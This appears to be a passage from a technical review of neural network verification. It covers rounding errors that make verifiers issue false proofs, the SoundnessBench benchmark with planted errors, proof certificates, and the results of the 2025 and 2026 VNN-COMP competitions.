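They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of these successes. Jia and Rinard attribute the other 238 cases to verifier timeouts and to rounding differences that interfered with the search, so these cases don't show that MIPVerify's proofs were right. The images were also deliberately borderline, so the results don't indicate how often a proof about a typical image is wrong.

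The incomplete verifier CROWN did better here. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the borderline versions, while MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. CROWN's loose bounds acted as a safety margin. A complete verifier returns "holds" even when a property is only barely true, so a tiny error near that boundary is enough to make its answer wrong.

Loose bounds do not guarantee a correct proof, however. When Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they obtained wrong proofs from CROWN too. They exploited a common shortcut in which the verifier merges layers whose ReLUs are always on. The merged weights are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network still computes the layers one by one and rounds after each.

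### Which network the proof is about

Making the verifier more precise solves only part of the problem. Suppose it correctly computes the sum above as 1. If the deployed network adds the terms in the order that gives 0, its output lies outside the verifier's bounds, even though those bounds are correct for exact arithmetic. A network can therefore classify an input correctly in exact arithmetic and in most deployments, but assign it a different class in an environment that uses another precision or order of addition. A verifier that considers only the exact network cannot detect this, even if it is complete, because the exact network does not have the fault.

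Zombori and colleagues conclude that verifiers should check the network as it runs, including rounding, even though this makes the problem significantly harder. Anyone claiming completeness would then have to specify the number format, software and hardware, as well as the networks and properties the claim covers.

Even a counterexample's validity depends on these details if it lies close to the boundary. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues checked every counterexample by running the network on a CPU with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but not independent of the implementation.

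A deployed network is in one respect easier to verify than its ideal counterpart, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. Single precision has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, and a computer can run a small one-input network on all of them. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, this exhaustive test is a sound and complete verifier for that implementation. It also works for sigmoid networks, even though nobody knows whether a complete verifier for them exists over the real numbers. However, a network with two inputs has about 4.5 × 10^18 input combinations, which is too many to test.

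### Test networks with planted errors

A wrong proof is hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every query about a group of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, as verified. No other tool had found a counterexample that contradicted these results. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

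Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch such cases. For each of the 26 networks, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels and planted an error near ten of them. The other ten stop developers from assuming that every property in the benchmark is false. Training aimed to give the planted errors a margin of no more than about 0.01, since attacks find errors with larger margins more easily. It also aimed to make the network resist attacks, and each round reused attack results from up to 300 recent rounds so that the network would keep resisting earlier attacks. Of the 260 planted errors, the benchmark keeps only the 206 that escaped every attack. If a verifier reports "holds" for any of these, its proof is false.

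They tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | the same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | one with tanh, two vision transformers |
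| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average, and the library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. The exact cause of the errors in Marabou is unknown, but its developers suspect its connection to the solver Gurobi.

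Agreement between verifiers can also mislead when they share a library. A single bug in the shared library made two tools give the same wrong answer, so a user who ran both as a precaution would have been wrongly reassured.

The clean results are weaker evidence than they look, because PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers, and a verifier that proves fewer properties has fewer chances to be wrong. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the properties without planted errors, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN when it split neurons. SoundnessBench is also a weak test for rounding, because its target margins are much larger than typical rounding errors. It is better suited to finding programming mistakes.

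The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench, as well as SAT ReLU, another benchmark whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and encodes each as a network, much as the NP-completeness proof does.

Without such benchmarks, a tool can give unsound answers that are rarely detected. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and returns UNSAT if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues list 204 UNSAT answers from SobolBox and only two incorrect results of any kind. Most of the UNSAT answers may well be right, but SobolBox has not proved any of them.

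Developers can also build simple checks into a verifier. ACT, another entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the outputs fall within its computed bounds. If a bug made ACT compute the bound z ≤ 0.4 for the example network, running the network on x = 0.5 would expose the mistake.

### Rounding outward

A verifier can make its own rounding harmless by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 then becomes the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2]. Subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the answer the computer gives, 0.

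The interval contains 0 only because the verifier added in the same order as the network. In the other order, outward rounding gives [1, 1], which is correct for exact arithmetic but excludes the deployed network's result. To cover the deployed network, the bounds must account for how it adds. Jia and Rinard credit DeepZ and DeepPoly with doing this for networks that compute their weighted sums directly. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs. If the user switches to the Winograd algorithm or a less precise number format after verification, the proof may no longer apply, so Jia and Rinard want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover.

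A verifier that rounds outward also loses some completeness. If it rounds its upper bound on the example network up to 0.50000006, the next number after 0.5 in single precision, it can't prove z ≤ 0.5 no matter how many times it splits. Jia and Rinard therefore describe this approach as "sound and nearly complete".

Exact fractions would avoid rounding errors but would probably take much more computing time. Every preparatory step, including computing the bounds on each neuron, would also have to be exact. The proof would then apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

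An easier approach is to verify a slightly larger region than the claim requires, for instance ε = 0.1 to claim robustness for 0.09999. This may well catch ordinary rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing, because the error in an unsound verifier's answer can be much larger than this margin.

### Quantized networks

One can also design the network so that rounding errors can be removed, instead of modelling them. In a quantized network, weights and activations can take only certain evenly spaced values. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, then every exact product is a multiple of s₀s₁, and so is every exact sum of products. If the floating-point error in a computed sum is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum.

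For example, if s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, the multiples are 1/256 (about 0.0039) apart. Rounding removes any error below 0.0019, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function, bit for bit.

Binarized networks go furthest in this direction by allowing only two values for each weight and activation. Jia and Rinard describe existing verification methods for them as sound and complete.

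The user has to train and deploy a quantized network in place of the original. Researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones. The completeness arguments for ReLU networks also don't carry over automatically, because rounding to fixed multiples produces a step function, and splitting a neuron into active and inactive cases doesn't make that function linear.

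### Proofs that another program can check

Users can easily check a counterexample, but a "holds" answer normally comes without evidence, so they have to trust a large, heavily optimised program. A proof certificate removes much of this need. In it, the verifier records why no counterexample exists, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, confirms each step. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that it is then enough to verify the checker instead of the verifier.

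*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou. Each one is a tree with a branching point for every split on a ReLU and a short proof at the end of every branch. For z ≤ 0.6 on the example network, the certificate could consist of one split on the first ReLU and these two proofs:

- If it is off, then p = 0. Since q is never negative, z = p − 2q is at most 0.
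- If it is on, then p = x. Adding q ≥ 0 and q ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2q ≥ x − 0.5, so z = x − 2q is at most 0.5.

Both results contradict z > 0.6. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the additions are right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split and the inequalities. The Farkas lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted combination of them gives such a contradiction. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes how the solver builds the tree while it searches, adding a node at each split and a list of weights whenever it rules out a branch.

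*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a certificate's size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network on the first aircraft property, and a certificate for a similar search would need about as many branching points.

The certificates also don't cover everything. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the checker would miss a mistake made at that stage. As of 2024, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features. The original checker, which is part of Marabou and written in C++, uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also make rounding errors.

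*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses the last problem with a new checker for Marabou's proof trees. Imandra combines a programming language with a theorem prover, so users can write a program and prove that it is correct. The checker relies on theorems proved this way when it accepts a contradiction at the end of a branch.

Users of most verifiers still have to take a "holds" answer on trust. Ladner and colleagues name certificates for all UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for the competition. Marabou's proofs guard against rounding and programming mistakes in the search, but they concern the network in exact arithmetic. Even a perfect certificate of this kind would not cover rounding differences in a deployed network that adds in a different order.

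Without a certificate and a matching implementation, the margin of a proof is useful to know. On the example network, a proof of z ≤ 0.6 leaves ample room for ordinary rounding, while a proof of z ≤ 0.5 leaves none. Zombori and colleagues show that margins offer little protection against a network designed to deceive the verifier.

Treating a doubtful "holds" as "unknown" is safer. After an "unknown", the user can run the verifier for longer, try another one, retrain the network or decide not to use it. After a false "holds", the user has no reason to do any of this and deploys the network with the fault. The competition's scoring reflects this difference by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer but none for an "unknown".

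## The VNN-COMP competitions: completeness under a time limit

Completeness proofs assume unlimited time, but users usually have a deadline. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) sets a time limit for each query, so its results show how much completeness helps in practice. In the July 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (94%). The tool nnenum, which is complete for ReLU networks, settled 1,378, fewer than the 1,551 settled by SuperSimple, a baseline tool that never splits a problem and is incomplete by design.

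### Rules and scoring

According to its website, VNN-COMP traces back to a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) covers eight teams and 20 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks and 13 tools from 11 teams, with Vanderbilt University and Stony Brook University entering two tools each.

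A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Tools had 20 seconds for each query about a small text classifier, about two minutes for each ACAS Xu query, and an average of 20 minutes for each query about VGGNet16, a large image classifier. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Teams can choose 64 processor threads without a GPU, or fewer threads with a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools used a GPU in 2026.

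The scoring was the same in 2025 and 2026:

- 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample
- 0 points for a timeout, a crash or "unknown"
- −150 points for a wrong answer

Tools that answer within the time limit get no bonus for speed. The organisers rerun the network on each claimed counterexample, and if two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. They then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes a benchmark with 12 queries count as much as one with 1,080.

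The penalty discourages guessing. A tool that is right with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%.

A complete verifier that runs out of time scores 0, the same as an incomplete one that stops without an answer after a second. Outside the competition, a user can let the complete verifier keep running, but this may not help much. In the worst case, each further level of splits doubles the number of subproblems, so doubling the time limit allows only one more level.

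### The 2026 results

The table lists the tools by rank. The classes and completeness claims come from the developers' descriptions and from the arguments for each method in earlier sections. The last three columns are numbers of queries in the main track.

| Tool | Class and method | Complete? | Score | Holds | Violated | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | mixed: linear bounds, splitting, mixed-integer solver | for ReLU, with exact final cases | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
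| Vibecheck | mixed: bounds, zonotopes, stars, mixed-integer solver | described as a "decision procedure" | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | reachability: zonotopes, splitting | for ReLU | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | satisfiability: clause learning | for ReLU | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | reachability: stars | for ReLU, in exact mode | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | reachability: zonotopes, splitting | no claim | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
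| Bright | mixed: linear bounds, splitting, mixed-integer solver | no claim | 1,001 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | reachability: stars | for ReLU, in exact mode | 985 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | reachability: linear bounds, no splitting | no | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | reachability: abstract bounds, splitting | no claim | 650 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | reachability: stars | for ReLU | 489 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
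| SobolBox | neither: sampling and optimisation | no, and unsound | 451 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | reachability: intervals, input splitting | claimed | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Most of the tools with a claim to completeness are reachability methods, including PyRAT, which placed third. NeuralSAT is the only one that is clearly a satisfiability method, and Marabou was not ranked in either year. Agate's claim to completeness is based on halving the input region and bounding each part with intervals. This method never proves z ≤ 0.5 on the example network z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

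Tools are penalized for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as for false proofs. Agate had 661 penalties on the text classifier benchmark, where 662 queries are violated, and finished with −97,530 points. Its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. nnenum settled 78% of the queries on the same benchmark but scored only 2.9 points out of 100 because of 54 penalties.

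Vibecheck, a new tool, came second. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it beat their older tool, nnenum, by a wide margin. It had no penalties in the main track, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the code is sound.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, also has a small advantage because its team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, alone or with others. But a benchmark enters this track only if at least half of the participants vote for it.

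### The 2025 results

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, and the extended track, for benchmarks with fewer votes, had nine. Kaulen and colleagues give two sets of results because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The strict check required a violation when the organisers reran the network, while the looser one allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The table uses the strict check except in the last column.

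| Tool | Score | Holds | Violated | Penalised | Penalised with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

NNV ranked above nnenum even though it settled 495 fewer queries, because every benchmark has the same weight. With the tolerance, the two swapped places. For every tool, the extra penalties in the last column match a fall in the number of accepted proofs. Some of the proofs no longer accepted may have been correct, and rejected only because of a counterexample that would not count without the tolerance.

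### Answers that nobody refuted

In most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence that the proof is correct when counterexamples are hard to find.

ACT got the full 100 points by reporting all 200 queries about two vision transformers as true, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123 of them. But the benchmark's creators had removed most of the queries for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT had ten penalties on other benchmarks, and Marabou's perfect result on vision transformers in 2023 turned out to be unsound, so ACT's score here needs independent confirmation.

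SobolBox shows the same problem on a smaller scale. On a benchmark of 21 queries about image generators, α,β-CROWN proved eight properties and refuted twelve. SobolBox received credit for proving nine, more than any other tool, although its "holds" answers are not proofs. Two penalties then reduced its benchmark score to zero.

Two opposite answers to the same query can both earn points. In a benchmark of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one query counted as both true and false. Ladner and colleagues describe a rule for borderline cases that probably explains this. A counterexample earns full points if its input is allowed and its output is within 0.0001 of a violation, but it can't be used to penalise a tool that proved the property.

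### Attack, bound, then split

Most of the successful tools work in stages:

1. Search for a counterexample with an attack or with sample inputs.
2. Try to prove the property with cheap bounds.
3. If both fail, split the problem or solve it exactly until time runs out.

On the example network, different queries end at different stages. For z ≤ 0.4, an attack that starts at x = 0.2 follows the slope upwards and soon passes x = 0.4, which disproves the property. The slope is zero at x = −0.5, so an attack that starts there makes no progress, and attacks usually try many starting points for this reason. For z ≤ 0.8, the attack fails, but linear bounds with good slopes give z ≤ 0.75, which proves the property. For z ≤ 0.6, the attack and the linear bounds fail, and a split on the first ReLU settles the query.

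This order makes sense because the first two stages are fast and either can settle a query. The third can take exponentially long, so it is best saved for queries that the first two leave unresolved. Some tools vary the scheme; Agate, for example, runs its attack and proof search in parallel.

SuperSimple consists of only the first two stages, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN shows roughly what the third adds. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A simple attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples that anyone finds, while most of the proofs seem to need splitting. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and solved no queries on some benchmarks with unusual networks.

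The benefit of splitting also varies a lot between benchmarks. On three malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 queries. On ACAS Xu it settled 92 of 186, while three tools that split settled all of them. SuperSimple is partly meant to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between modern verifiers.

### Network size and difficulty

The table compares four tools on networks of very different sizes. Each cell gives the number of properties proved, refuted and left unsolved.

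| Benchmark | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 / 12 / 0 | 0 / 8 / 72 | 0 / 9 / 71 | none solved |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 130 / 47 / 9 | 54 / 38 / 94 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 139 / 38 / 23 | 75 / 35 / 90 | 80 / 10 / 110 | 0 / 35 / 165 |
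| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 18 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 / 3 | none solved | none solved |

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu. In 2017, Reluplex needed 110 hours for the 41 networks on which it proved the first property. In 2026, PyRAT proved each of the first 45 queries on the organisers' list in under three seconds, not counting start-up time.

TinyImageNet is harder, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 23 queries. PyRAT, which is complete for ReLU networks, left 90 unsolved. SuperSimple proved nothing here, but this is weak evidence about fast bounds in general, because the people who built the benchmark removed the images that basic CROWN could verify.

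Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. PyRAT and NNV failed on nearly every query about the smallest network in the table, while α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about a network 500,000 times as large. The queries also differ in other ways. The LSNC-ReLU queries concern stability over ring-shaped regions of the system's states and have a time limit of about 27 seconds each. The VGGNet16 queries allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and changing one pixel may leave nearly all the ReLUs stable.

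The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 queries, while PyRAT settled 94 and NNV 57. The traffic sign benchmark uses binarized networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of its 45 queries. No tool proved any property, but the remaining nine may also be false.

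Training also affects how often a verifier finishes within the time limit. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be verifiable and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 queries for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out. He then built a benchmark of 60 queries, deliberately including 18 of the timeouts and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

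With a GPU and a few minutes per query, the best tools can often settle questions about how small input changes affect networks with millions of parameters. Even the competition's largest network is tiny compared with a large language model, which has billions of parameters.

### Whether one verifier is enough

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested whether the top-ranked verifier is the best choice for every local robustness query. He compared eight verifiers that he classes as complete, five running on CPUs and three on GPUs. He took 41 MNIST networks and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from earlier research and ran 100 images through each, for a total of 7,900 queries. The main analysis used ε = 0.012. The whole study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

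Competition teams can adapt their tools to the benchmarks, but König left every tool at its default settings, as a typical user might. The table shows how many queries the verifiers settled on ReLU networks without max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each window.

| Networks | Queries | Any of five CPU tools | All five | Any of three GPU tools | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
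| MNIST | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 972 | 0 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

König also measured each tool's marginal contribution, which is the number of queries that it alone solved, because these gaps don't prove that the tools complement each other. The gap would be largest if one tool solved every query and another solved none, but the second tool would then add nothing. If tool A solves six queries, tool B solves five, and together they solve eight, A contributes three and B contributes two. He also used Shapley values, which average a tool's contribution over all the smaller sets of tools it could join. He concluded that the top verifiers strongly complement each other, and found the same in the results of the 2022 competition, where nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, each solved many queries that the other couldn't.

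In his results for tanh networks, for example, the CPU tool VeriNet settled 556 of 600 queries on the MNIST networks, while the two GPU tools that support tanh settled 319 between them. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet settled none and the GPU tools settled 497. Completeness can't explain this difference, because the usual completeness arguments don't cover tanh.

König counted every "holds" or "violated" answer as solved, and some of the tools don't return counterexamples by default, so the counts may include wrong answers. The tools are also several years old. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled every query in 13 of the 24 main benchmarks, so a second tool could add no answers there. It left 209 queries unsolved in the other 11, and a second tool may be worth trying on queries like these. A second tool also provides a check on the first if the two don't share code.

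### Choosing a verifier

An "unknown" result is acceptable if the user only needs a lower bound. For example, developers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Counting every timeout as a failure can make this figure too low but never too high.

Comparing two networks is harder. Two of the classifiers in Kaulen's benchmark have the same design, but one is wider. For the narrower one, the certified accuracy is 66.0% and 6.6% of the queries timed out, so the true figure lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wider one, it lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. The narrower network looks more robust, but resolving the queries that timed out could reverse the order. A developer would have a good reason to spend more time on those queries, and a complete verifier would be the right tool.

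A user who wants to repair a network needs counterexamples, and a tool that is good at proofs may not provide them. On a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples. n2v, by contrast, found more counterexamples than NeuralSAT across the main track but fewer than half as many proofs. An easy way to compensate for a verifier that rarely finds violations is to run a separate attack first.

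The hardware and the number of queries matter too. König points out that a CPU tool can work on a different query on each core, while a GPU tool usually needs the whole GPU for one query. Someone with thousands of easy queries and a machine with many cores may therefore do better with a CPU tool than the rankings suggest. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, so configuring them takes effort. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, which may matter more to an occasional user than a few places in the ranking.

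A sensible first step with a new network is to run an attack and compute fast bounds on a sample of the real queries. If these methods settle nearly all the queries, a complete verifier can deal with the rest. If most remain "unknown", running the verifier with a longer time limit will show whether splitting makes progress. If it doesn't, retraining the network to be verifiable or proving a weaker property may be more productive than waiting.
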